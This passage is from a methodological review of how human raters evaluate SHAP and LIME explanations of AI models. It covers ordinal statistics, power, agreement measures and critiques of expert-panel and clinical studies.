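The intervals in the table come from the standard formula, mean ± t × SD / √n, where n is the number of raters and t is 2.78 for a panel of five. For the first item this gives 4.60 ± 0.68, or 3.9 to 5.3, which extends above the highest possible rating. The formula assumes that the means of repeated samples would scatter symmetrically, which is a poor assumption for five answers near the end of a scale. An interval based on the number of raters who agreed avoids this assumption. All five clinicians agreed with the item, so the exact 95% interval for the share of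 similar clinicians who would agree is 48% to 100%. This interval still assumes that the five are a random sample, which is not true because they are colleagues at one institution.

Algeffari and colleagues call the ratings hypothesis-generating, ask for larger panels, and describe the answers about adoption as hypothetical willingness rather than evidence of clinical benefit.

### Why averages can mislead

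Ratings are ordinal, meaning that the answers have an order but no known distances between them. Averaging ratings treats the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", which may be wrong.

Suppose ten people rate two explanations. The first gets ten 4s and averages 4.0. The second gets four 5s and six 3s and averages 3.8, so the first appears better. But if people reserve the top answer for something exceptional, that answer might deserve a value of 6 instead of 5. The same answers would then give the second explanation an average of 4.2, higher than the first.

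*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) shows that averaging ratings can produce false alarms, missed effects and reversed rankings. Uneven steps between rating points are only one cause. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), who summarise the argument, add that answers often pile up at one end of the scale and that opinions may vary more about one thing than another. If an explanation divides its readers, those who like it cannot rate it above 5, but those who dislike it can go down to 1, which lowers its average. According to Liddell and Kruschke, averaging several questions does not help.

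The alternative they recommend can also be disputed. In *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), a post on the blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, a standard t test and an ordinal model lead to opposite conclusions about the star ratings of two films. The ordinal model fits the ratings much better. But a reader objected that he would still choose the film it ranked lower, and that one film had ten times as many ratings as the other. The blogger replied that the model accounts for the number of ratings, but agreed that its estimated mean is not the only guide to quality, since consistency also matters.

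### Tests and models for ordered answers

For a small panel, the simplest remedy is to print every answer, as in the table above. This takes hardly more space than a mean and standard deviation, and it requires no assumptions about the distances between points on the rating scale.

Researchers often compare ratings with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two explanations or the Friedman test for three or more. The Wilcoxon test subtracts each rater's answer for one explanation from their answer for the other, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same explanation. The Friedman test ranks each rater's own answers and compares the ranks across explanations. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that, of the two, only the Friedman test avoids assuming equal steps between points on the rating scale, because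 the Wilcoxon test subtracts one answer from another. They reviewed 94 papers from the 2024 edition of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal answers made this assumption.

With only five raters comparing two explanations, a two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold. If the explanations are equally good, each rater is equally likely to favor either one, which gives 32 equally likely patterns. All five raters favor the same explanation in two of those patterns, so even a unanimous panel has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063. A significant result requires at least six raters. If five raters all rank three explanations in the same order, a Friedman test does give a significant result, but a follow-up Wilcoxon test on any two of the three cannot.

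Ordinal mixed models use more of the information. They assume that each rater has a continuous opinion, which the scale cuts into categories at certain thresholds. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of an answer of k or lower is

P(answer ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − β − u − v)

Here τₖ is the threshold between answers k and k + 1, β is the effect of the explanation method, u is how generously the rater scores overall, and v is the effect of the case. The model includes v because some patients' charts are easier to read than others. It estimates the thresholds from the data, so they don't have to be evenly spaced.

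Syiem and Velloso illustrate the thresholds with a scale on which 10% of people answer 1 and 15% answer 2. The first threshold is at −1.28, because 10% of a normal curve lies below that point, and the second is at −0.67, because 25% lies below it. If a better explanation raises everyone's opinion by 0.5, the share who answer 1 falls from 10% to about 4%, and the share who answer 1 or 2 falls from 25% to about 12%.

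In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) fitted ordinal models to real ratings of computer-generated text, then used the results to simulate experiments in which one system really was better. An ordinal model with 50 texts per system detected the difference about as often as a linear model with 100. The advantage was largest when raters varied a lot and the difference was small. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinal model, because an ordinal model also generated the simulated data.

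Averages and ordinal models often agree in practice. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports that ordinal models of an expert panel's ratings of simulated counselling gave results in the same direction as the averages. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) uses only averages for its three-point scale because the ordinal model was unstable when most answers were at the top or bottom. The instability is worse with a five-person panel, which gives far too few answers to estimate four thresholds and the variation between raters.

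### How many raters a comparison needs

Suppose ten experts rate both SHAP and LIME for clarity, the size of one panel in the next section. SHAP averages 0.3 points more, and the differences within raters have a standard deviation of 1.0. The 95% interval for the true difference is

0.3 ± 2.26 × 1.0 / √10 = 0.3 ± 0.7

The interval for the difference between the SHAP and LIME ratings runs from −0.4 to 1.0, so the data are compatible with a small advantage for LIME, no difference, or an advantage of up to a full point for SHAP. A result of "no significant difference" from this panel therefore does not show that the two methods are equally clear.

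Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power at the usual threshold, the number of raters is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)² = 7.84 × (1.0 / 0.3)² ≈ 87

A small correction for estimating the standard deviation brings this to about 90 raters. Ten raters would detect the difference about one time in seven, and thirty would detect it just over a third of the time.

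Low power also distorts significant results. With ten raters and a standard deviation of 1.0, a difference has to exceed 0.7 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.3, any significant result in favour of SHAP will be more than twice the true difference. These calculations use averages, which have the faults described above, but they are good enough for planning. Researchers planning to use an ordinal model can simulate it, as Howcroft and Rieser did, using the code they published.

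### Measuring agreement

A mean cannot show whether raters agreed about which explanations were clear. Suppose two clinicians, A and B, sort 20 SHAP charts into three categories:

| | B: unclear | B: partly clear | B: clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: unclear** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **A: partly clear** | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **A: clear** | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two clinicians give the same answer for 12 of the 20 charts, or 60%. Each uses the three categories 6, 8 and 6 times, so chance alone would produce an expected agreement of (36 + 64 + 36) / 400 = 34%. Cohen's kappa divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.60 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.39.

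This treats "unclear" against "clear" as no worse than "unclear" against "partly clear". Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights count a two-step disagreement twice as much as a one-step disagreement, and quadratic weights count it four times as much.

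The choice matters a great deal. A second pair of clinicians could also use the categories 6, 8 and 6 times and agree on 12 charts, but on each of the other eight, one could choose "unclear" and the other "clear".

| Measure | Disagreements of one step | Disagreements of two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.52 | 0.05 |
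| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.68 | −0.30 |

A paper that reports a kappa of 0.67 should therefore name the weights. *A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients* (2016) notes that reporting guidelines recommend kappa for such scales without saying which weights to choose. *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (2012) recommends linear weights, because quadratic weights can make exact agreement on the middle category irrelevant. If both clinicians in the first pair rate ten more charts "partly clear", exact agreement rises from 60% to 73% and linear kappa from 0.52 to 0.58, but quadratic kappa stays at 0.67.

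Kappa in this form compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and allows for missing answers. Its formula has the same structure, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The ordinal version measures the distance between two answers by how many of the panel's answers fall between them. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with four observers, twelve items and seven missing answers. Alpha is 0.743 if the categories are treated as unordered, 0.815 if they are treated as ordered and 0.849 if they are treated as equally spaced.

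All these measures give odd results when nearly every rating is high, as is common for clarity. Suppose two clinicians each rate 20 charts and call all but one clear, but each picks a different chart as unclear. They agree on 90% of the charts, but their kappa is −0.05 because chance alone would produce slightly more agreement. The low value shows that these charts vary too little to test whether the clinicians can tell clear charts from unclear ones.

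Low agreement can also mean that the question is vague, since raters may take "clear" in any of the three senses from the previous section. Howcroft and Rieser report that raters given more detailed instructions agreed more about the same generated texts, which suggests that at least some of the original disagreement came from the wording.

Alternatively, raters may understand the question in the same way but need different things. The novice data scientists in the previous section preferred simple bar plots, and the experts preferred dense displays. Averaging their ratings would describe neither group, and training everyone to give the same answer would hide a real difference. Researchers can check for such differences by asking the same people again a few weeks later. If each person repeats their earlier answers but people still differ from one another, the differences are probably real.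 This check would be useful wherever agreement is low, as it was between paired clinicians in a study from Pavia discussed in a later section.

### Many cases, few people

Researchers sometimes try to make up for a small panel by giving each person more to rate. Five clinicians who each rate 100 charts produce 500 ratings, but some clinicians are generous with every chart and others are strict with every chart. Suppose the total variance of the ratings is 1.0, of which 0.25 comes from differences between clinicians, 0.25 from differences between charts, and 0.50 from everything else. The variance of the overall mean is then

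0.25 / 5 + 0.25 / 100 + 0.50 / 500 = 0.0535

When five clinicians each rate 100 charts, the mean of their 500 ratings is about as precise as the mean of 19 independent ratings. Its standard error is 0.23, but a calculation that ignores the clustering of ratings by clinician gives 0.045, about a fifth of that. Raising the number of charts to 1,000 would reduce the standard error only to 0.22, because there would still be five clinicians.

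If every clinician rates both SHAP and LIME, differences in their general strictness cancel out of the comparison, but a personal preference for one method does not. Collecting ratings of more charts from the same clinician only measures that preference more precisely. A statistical model can account for this by letting the difference in ratings between systems vary by rater and by item, as in an example from Howcroft and Rieser. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, uses a simpler version that accounts for generous raters and easy cases.

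A large number of cases can also make negligible agreement statistically significant. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) calculates that 200 conversations with five raters each give 80% power to detect an intraclass correlation of about 0.06. At that level, only 6% of the variance in ratings comes from differences between the conversations, and even the average of five raters would have a reliability of 0.24. Ratings may therefore be mostly noise even when agreement is significantly better than chance.

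### Many questions and many tests

If a study compares two explanations on seven independent questions and tests each at the 0.05 level, it has a 30% chance of at least one significant result even when the explanations do not differ. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.007. A panel of eight could not meet that threshold on a Wilcoxon test even if all eight members favored the same explanation, because the smallest p-value the test can give with eight raters is 0.008.

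People's answers to different questions about an explanation are rarely independent. Shoppers' ratings of understandability and satisfaction, for example, were almost perfectly correlated. This makes the correction stricter than necessary, but it also means that seven answers from one person can't be treated as answers from seven people.

Better statistical models do not remove the problem of chance findings. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a virtual-reality training study that had originally reported no differences in workload between four conditions. Using ordinal models, they found two differences, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.037. But they made 27 comparisons, testing three conditions against the fourth on each of nine workload questions. If the conditions did not differ, about 1.4 of these comparisons would be expected to give p-values below 0.05 by chance, so the two new results are weak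 evidence that the original analysis missed a real difference.

Researchers can avoid most of this by choosing one main question before they collect answers and treating the rest as exploratory. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which compares advice from people and language models on effectiveness, warmth, clarity and other qualities, reports uncorrected p-values but labels the comparisons exploratory, as its authors had planned. Without such a plan, researchers can quote whichever of their seven averages is highest, and readers may think a 4.60 for agreement with medical knowledge is a rating of clarity.

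## Expert panels that rate SHAP and LIME

Few papers that propose a way to explain AI models test it on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

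The true share is probably higher, because the search only caught phrases built on words like "human" or "user". It would have missed "expert evaluation", the term used in the abstract of this section's main study. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five included a test with users, so even by that count most explanation methods have no evidence that people understand them.

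The 128 tests also varied in quality. Thirteen of the papers don't give the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no, or compared it with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. By these standards, a study in which ten specialists score two established methods on eight attributes is good.

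### Ten researchers compare LIME and SHAP

Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026), in *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, organised an expert panel to rate SHAP and LIME. Architectural technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in a program's overall structure cause later, for example when developers let two modules depend on each other because separating them would take too long. Developers often admit to such shortcuts in issue reports, where they record problems and planned changes. Sutoyo and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that researchers often use to sort texts, to find these admissions. It did so only moderately well, with an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases) of 0.72 out of 1.

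They then used LIME and SHAP to show which words had influenced the model, and invited 17 software researchers to judge the results, of whom ten took part. All 17 were associate professors or above with at least five years' experience in the subject, and the organisers found them through publications, recommendations and personal contacts. The experts looked at explanations for reports that the model had labelled as debt and for reports that it had not, then scored each method on a five-point scale.

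| Attribute | What the definition asks | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Will the model act as intended? | 3.40 | 3.10 |
| Informativeness | Is there enough information to support a decision? | 3.30 | 3.50 |
| Interactivity | Can users adjust or query the model? | 3.50 | 3.30 |
| Fairness | Are the model's decisions unbiased? | 3.80 | 3.20 |
| Confidence | Does the model show how certain it is? | 3.70 | 3.50 |
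| Accessibility | Can end users understand it, including non-technical ones? | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| Causality | Does it help to find possible causal relationships? | 4.10 | 3.10 |
| Transferability | Can people reuse the model in other contexts? | 3.50 | 3.10 |

LIME scored higher than SHAP on seven of the eight attributes, but accessibility and causality accounted for 2.6 points of its 4.3-point total lead. Several of the other gaps are tiny. With ten raters, a gap of 0.2 in the average score is a difference of two points in total, which could come from a single expert. SHAP led only on informativeness, by no more than 0.2.

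Sutoyo and colleagues report no significance tests, standard deviations or measure of agreement between the experts, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence is for even the largest gap, LIME's lead over SHAP on accessibility. Four experts could have produced that gap by giving LIME a 5 and SHAP a 1 while the other six scored the two methods equally, and a Wilcoxon test on those ratings would not be significant. The same gap would be strong evidence of a difference if all ten experts had preferred LIME by a point or two.

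Five of the ten experts preferred LIME overall, four preferred SHAP and one found them equally effective. The paper nevertheless concludes that most experts preferred LIME, and that both methods "significantly improved practitioners' understanding and trust". The experts were academics, and the study did not measure their understanding or trust without an explanation, so it cannot show that either improved.

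Another problem is that most of the definitions describe the model, which was the same for both methods. Changing the display does not make a classifier fairer, but the panel scored its fairness 3.80 with LIME's bar chart and 3.20 with SHAP's highlighted text. Its transferability scores also differed by 0.4. LIME scored slightly higher on confidence too, although SHAP should have had an advantage there, since its display in the published example includes the model's probability (0.93) and LIME's is a bar chart of words. Any one of these gaps could be chance, but together they look like the halo effect in the online shoppers' ratings, with LIME's readability raising its other scores.

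Accessibility is the rating closest to clarity, but the experts were judging it on behalf of other people. One called the SHAP plot "much more confusing to someone who may not have expertise in machine learning", but also said its highlighted text gave better insight into the model's decisions than LIME did. That expert apparently had no trouble with SHAP, so a low accessibility score from them would be a prediction about non-technical users. Researchers could test it by showing the plot to such users.

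### What a causality rating can mean

LIME got its highest rating for causality, but it is hard to say what the experts were rating. The published example is an issue report from Camel, a program that connects other programs. The report is about parts of the code that depend on each other in a circle, and the highlighted words include "dependency", "decoupled" and "refactor" (to restructure code without changing what it does).

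An expert might give a high score because these words seem to have caused the model's answer. Both methods are meant to estimate that effect, but a reader can't confirm it from the display. To check, someone would have to delete "refactor" from the report and run the model again.

Another expert might mean that the words point to the causes of the debt. "Dependency" arguably does, but "refactor" names a developer's proposed fix rather than a cause. The study's own definition is weaker than either reading. It only requires that explanations might help identify possible causal relationships to test later, and almost any list of influential words could do that.

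The score of 4.10 doesn't show which of these the experts had in mind. LIME may have scored a full point higher because of its format, since a column of bars sorted by length looks like a list of causes ranked by importance. In the published SHAP display, the reader has to find the important words in the text.

### Earlier comparisons with different winners

A project on very similar material had already favoured SHAP. Ledel and Herbold (2022), in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, published a plan for rating explanations of a relative of BERT that sorts issue reports into bugs and everything else. Three members of the research team would each judge LIME and SHAP on 3,092 reports, which they expected to take between 33 and 66 working days per person. For every explanation, the rater would give +1, 0 or −1 on four points:

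- the important words have a clear relationship to the prediction
- the words are unambiguous
- the words have a contextual relationship with each other
- the explanation offers insight into how the model works

Ledel and Herbold predicted that SHAP would score higher than LIME. They planned to show explanations from both methods in the same format, with the ten most important items coloured in the text and a bar chart above it.

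The finished comparison covered 3,090 reports. On the combined scale from −4 to 4, SHAP had a median of 2.67 and LIME 2.00. Most of the difference came from ambiguity and context, because the team's version of SHAP can select phrases while LIME selects single words. In one report, LIME selected "same" and "connection", while SHAP selected "the connection might change". Sutoyo and colleagues mention this advantage of SHAP when they review the earlier work, although their own panel favored LIME.

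The phrases also revealed which method the raters were judging, and the raters belonged to the team that had predicted SHAP's success. Agreement between them was low. Two considered all ten items when they judged ambiguity and context, whereas the third gave most weight to the top few and rated more generously as a result. One rater's scores showed no difference between the methods. The averages were very stable because they covered thousands of explanations, but they reflected the judgments of only three people.

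Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, studied lay people instead of experts. Their model forecast how many deals a consultancy in Helsinki would close each month, using records of its sales meetings. Sixty people from a university environment each saw ten forecasts; 20 people were given LIME explanations, 20 were given SHAP explanations and 20 were given none.

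The LIME group said the explanation had helped in 86 of 200 cases and the SHAP group in 82 (p = 0.867). Satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 5 averaged 2.95 for LIME and 2.60 for SHAP. With 20 people in each group and standard deviations of about 1.5, that difference could easily be due to chance too. Saluja and colleagues still describe their results as slightly favouring LIME.

People who saw no explanation said they understood the forecast in only 7 of 200 cases. But they rated the experience of taking the survey highest, at 3.95, compared with 3.60 in the LIME group and 3.05 in the SHAP group. Saluja and colleagues suggest that the survey was simpler without explanations.

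Four of the same five researchers found a different order that year with medical images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (Knapič, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of a model that detects bleeding in pictures from a capsule camera that patients swallow. It compared LIME and SHAP with Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which varies part of the input, records the range of outputs this produces, and reports where the actual output lies in that range. Again, 60 lay people took part in groups of 20, one group per method.

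Average satisfaction on the same 0 to 5 scale was 2.00 for LIME, 3.20 for SHAP and 3.75 for CIU. SHAP's lead over LIME was statistically significant this time, but CIU's lead over SHAP was not. The comparison was not neutral, because Knapič and colleagues had predicted that people would do best with CIU, and one of them, Kary Främling, had published the CIU software for images.

Knapič and colleagues found no evidence that the more satisfying explanation led to better decisions. With SHAP, people classified an average of 13.40 of 16 images correctly, down from 14.05 when the same people had no explanation. With LIME, they classified 14.15 correctly, up from 13.95. None of these differences was significant. The SHAP group also took longer to finish, averaging 23 minutes compared with 16 for the LIME group. In the LIME group, less satisfied people tended to classify more images correctly, while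 in the SHAP group more satisfied people did. These two correlations may be due to chance, because the study tested many of them in groups of only 20 people.

### Why the order changes

| Study | Raters of LIME and SHAP | LIME display | SHAP display | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saluja and colleagues | 40 lay people | coloured bars | dots | LIME, not significant |
| Knapič and colleagues | 40 lay people | yellow outlines on the image | green and red areas for both possible answers | SHAP |
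| Ledel and Herbold's project | 3 members of the team | single words in the text, with bars | phrases in the text, with bars | SHAP |
| Sutoyo and colleagues | 10 researchers | bars | highlighted text with a probability axis | LIME, not tested |

LIME was rated higher than SHAP in the two studies where LIME's explanations had bars and SHAP's did not. Four studies are too few to prove that the bars were responsible, but some participants said they were. In the sales study, the researchers drew each SHAP explanation as a summary plot, which normally shows many predictions at once as a cloud of dots. For one forecast, it shows a single dot in each row. Participants asked for bars or lines instead of dots, colours to separate positive from negative scores, and a label on the horizontal axis. A designer could do all of this without altering SHAP itself.

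The type of data matters because it determines whether an explanation is made up of words, phrases or columns. In text, a method that can select phrases has an advantage over one that selects single words. In a table of sales figures, neither method has that advantage because both score the same columns. LIME had a different advantage there because its display, unlike SHAP's, showed a condition beside each input, such as whether the hours spent in meetings were below a certain value. Readers could take the condition as a reason for the prediction.

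The content of an explanation depends partly on the method's settings. Knapič and colleagues limited LIME to ten patches of the image, while they ran CIU with 50 patches and a threshold for including them. Participants complained that the explanations should cover a larger area, so a higher limit might have raised LIME's score. LIME also uses random samples, so a second run may produce a different explanation. For one month in the sales study, LIME and SHAP shared only three of their top five inputs. LIME's most important input was the time that sales staff had spent in meetings, which lowered the forecast. SHAP's was the number of meetings about top clients in the previous month, which raised it. The two displays that people rated therefore differed in what they said about the model as well as in their visual design.

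Ratings also depend on the questions and the task. Ledel and Herbold asked about ambiguity and context, which favors explanations that use phrases. Sutoyo and colleagues asked whether non-technical users could cope, and a simple picture does well on that question. With the medical images, participants could see the bleeding for themselves, so an outline around the right spot may have looked like a good explanation whatever the model had used. Nobody could check a forecast of next month's sales in the same way by looking at a table of meetings.

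To find out how much of a rating is due to the method rather than the display, researchers would have to show each method's scores in both displays and have people rate all four combinations. None of these four studies did this, so their results can't show that people generally find LIME clearer than SHAP, or the reverse. At most, they can help someone choose between those particular displays for a similar task.

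### A panel that rates a single method

Some panels see only one method, like the five clinicians in the previous section's diabetes study. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 practising cardiologists for *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*. The system in the study looks for abnormal beats in the signal from a wearable heart monitor. SHAP scores the model's 40 inputs, and a language model turns the highest scores into a short report that states the decision, ranks the reasons, adds a clinical interpretation and ends with a caution. The language model is instructed to use only the SHAP results and the measured values.

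Khalid and colleagues conclude that the explanations are clear and plausible and raise diagnostic confidence. They report that 91.7% of the cardiologists trusted the system more, which is 11 of the 12. (The exact 95% interval for that share runs from 62% to nearly 100%.)

The figure measures trust, however, and more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. The system also includes a detector that warns of possible tampering with the signal, so trust in the system covers more than its explanations. The cardiologists' approval of the reports can't be credited to SHAP alone, because a language model chose the wording and supplied the clinical interpretation. A cardiologist who likes the report might still find a SHAP chart confusing.

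A percentage like this also needs a comparison group. In the survey by Silva and colleagues, ratings were high even without explanations. If 11 of 12 cardiologists would also have reported more trust after reading a fluent paragraph without SHAP scores, the explanation would have added nothing to their reported trust.

### Which ratings measure plausibility

An expert's approval of a heart report can easily become a rating of plausibility. One of the model's 40 inputs is the width of the QRS complex, the sharp spike in the trace when the heart's main chambers are activated. A spike wider than about 120 milliseconds is a textbook sign of a beat that started in the wrong place. If the report lists a wide QRS complex as the main reason, a cardiologist can see the wide spike in the trace and agree. As with the invented sepsis warning, this agreement doesn't show that the model relied on the sign.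 Another 12 inputs describe the energy and entropy of the signal in different frequency bands. Few cardiologists will have firm expectations about those, so a report that lists them may seem less convincing even if it describes the model equally well.

The comparisons of LIME and SHAP include similar questions under other names. Sutoyo and colleagues write that their panel was mainly meant to check whether the highlighted words and the reasoning matched the experts' own understanding of architectural debt, which is almost a definition of plausibility. Ledel and Herbold's first point requires the important words to fit a published definition of a bug. Their fourth, about insight into the model, sounds like a question about faithfulness. But the raters saw only the display, so an invented explanation with sensible words could have earned the same +1.

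Knapič and colleagues asked participants whether explanations were correct. Each person judged 12 images, five of which came with a wrong explanation, and the average number of right answers was 8.85 for LIME, 8.65 for SHAP and 10.25 for CIU. As with satisfaction scores, people could only compare the marked area with what they saw in the picture, although this measure looks more objective. The researchers had checked, with a physician's help, that the explanations they presented as correct marked at least part of the right area. If the model had responded to a reflection at the edge of the image, a careful participant would have called a faithful explanation wrong.

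### The case for small panels

Sutoyo and colleagues defend their panel as a judgement study, in which researchers choose participants for their knowledge and do not try to represent a wider population. They accept that their results may not hold for practitioners and recommend a representative sample for later work. This is a reasonable way to begin, because experts have little time and a small panel is enough to find basic problems such as an unlabelled axis.

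A small panel can be enough to find faults in a design. If one cardiologist in 12 misreads a chart in a way that could harm a patient, the designers should fix the chart whether the true rate is 2% or 20%. The complaints about dots, colours and labels in the sales study are useful for the same reason. Participants in the medical-image study wanted text alongside the pictures and a way to ask for more detail, and some of the software experts asked for interactive displays. Designers can use such comments, unlike an average rating of 3.30, to decide what to try next.

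A claim that one method is clearer than another needs different evidence, because it concerns what most people would say. Sutoyo and colleagues go on to make such a claim when they cite a "clear expert preference for LIME" in their advice to practitioners, but a vote of five to four is too weak to support it. Suh and colleagues would also want to know how the participants are connected to the researchers, which many papers don't report. They warn that experts who help build an explanation method can be far too confident that they understand it.

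When experts' comments are used as design feedback, adding a missing label is safe, but removing something because it looks odd is riskier. The explanations shown to the software experts highlighted words such as "from", "class" and "camel", and several experts suggested filtering out irrelevant items. Sutoyo and colleagues agree, and treat these words as a limitation of current explanation methods. But Camel is one of the ten projects that supplied the issue reports. If its reports describe architectural debt more often than those of other projects, the model may have learned to treat the name as a clue, much as the classifier in the original LIME paper learned to use message headers. Filtering out the name would then make the explanation cleaner but hide a real fault in the model. An engineer could test this by replacing "camel" with the name of another project and running the model again.

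## Controlled comparisons of how the same scores are presented

The studies in the previous section changed the method and the display together, so people who preferred LIME may only have preferred the bars. A cleaner experiment keeps the model, its predictions and its SHAP or LIME scores fixed and varies only how the scores are presented. Ten of the 12 cardiologists recruited by Khalid and colleagues called the report about an abnormal beat clear, but none saw a plain SHAP chart to compare it with.

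### Blood orders before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They read short written cases, made a decision about each one, and decided again after receiving advice from an AI system. The advice contained the result alone, the result with SHAP scores, or the result with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. There were six cases for each form of advice, in a counterbalanced design to keep practice and fatigue from favouring one form.

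The experiment measured how far clinicians moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a clinician first orders 2 units of blood, the system advises 6 and the clinician settles on 5, the weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. A clinician who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who fully adopts it scores 1. The score measures the change as a share of the gap between the first answer and the advice, so moving from 5 units to an advised 6 scores 1 even though it is a smaller change than moving from 2 to 5. The score is undefined when the first answer already matches the advice. An average of 0.50 can mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

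The clinicians also filled in the System Usability Scale and Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction and trust scales. The last three rows of the table combine the published averages for residents, fellows and faculty.

| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
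| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Every measure rose at both steps. The rise in satisfaction from 18.6 to 27.0 means little, because the scale's items are about "the explanation" and the clinicians who saw only the result had no explanation to judge. The comparison between SHAP alone and SHAP with clinical text is more useful. With the text added, satisfaction rose by 4.9 points, trust by 2.1, usability by 4.2 and weight of advice by about 0.12.

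On a five-point scale, clinicians' agreement that the system was easy to use rose from 3.60 with the result alone to 3.94 with SHAP and 4.17 with the clinical text. But agreement that it was unnecessarily complex stayed near 1.95, and neither the expected need for technical support nor the need to learn a lot first changed significantly. All five positively worded usability items rose significantly, while only one of the five negatively worded items fell, the one about inconsistency. The largest change was in the wish to use the system frequently, which rose from 2.97 to 4.08. This pattern looks more like growing general approval than the removal of a particular difficulty, although few clinicians had found the system complex to begin with.

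### Surgical departments and the limits of weight of advice

Among clinicians from surgical departments, satisfaction rose from 17.95 with the result alone to 31.00 with SHAP and clinical text, but weight of advice, the behavioural measure, rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 (p = 0.670 across the three forms). In medical departments, satisfaction rose slightly less, from 20.46 to 32.00, but weight of advice rose much more, from 0.53 to 0.79.

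Surgeons may have given the advice more weight with the explanation, but their group may have been too small to show it. The published averages fit a surgical group of only 20 people, whose individual weights varied widely (the standard deviations are 0.39 and 0.29). If each person's two weights correlate at 0.5, the 95% interval for the change of 0.10 runs from −0.06 to 0.26. The upper end equals the change in the medical departments, so the data don't show that the two groups reacted differently. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another is not a test of the difference between them. The rise in surgeons' satisfaction was about two standard deviations, large enough to detect with 20 people, whereas the change in weight of advice was closer to a quarter of one.

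The surgical result is still a good reason not to infer behaviour from satisfaction. According to the abstract, trust, satisfaction and usability correlated with acceptance across the whole experiment, but a correlation in a mixed group doesn't guarantee that a more pleasing display will change what a particular department does.

Following the advice can also lead to a worse decision. If the patient in the example needed 2 units, the clinician was right at first and the advice made the order worse, but the weight of advice is still 0.75. A colleague who correctly ignored the system would score 0. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need cases with a known right answer, including some in which the system is wrong.

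The clinical interpretation also added both content and length. It may have helped because it connected the scores to the patient, or because a longer and more professional text seemed more authoritative. The second possibility is serious because *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations of chatbot answers made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The study could have given another group of clinicians a text of the same length that only restated the SHAP scores in sentences. A higher weight of advice for the clinical text would then be due to its content.

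### Charts with text from a language model

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people recruited online the same seven displays with and without an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The displays included a LIME chart for heart-attack risk, SHAP arrows for one patient's risk of death and a SHAP summary plot for manufacturing quality. Each person saw all seven displays in one condition and then all seven in the other, in random order.

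With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. The gains were about the same among the 75 participants who passed every attention and honesty check, and slightly larger in an earlier sample of 63 people, who read text by the older model GPT-4o. So the effect on the ratings is well supported, at least for this kind of text.

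The SHAP summary plot had the lowest rating for understanding without text, 3.11, and one of the largest gains when text was added, 0.41. This fits the complaints about that plot in earlier sections. People who seldom used explanation tools gained more than those who used them often, although the sample seems unusual because 59% claimed to use such tools at least weekly.

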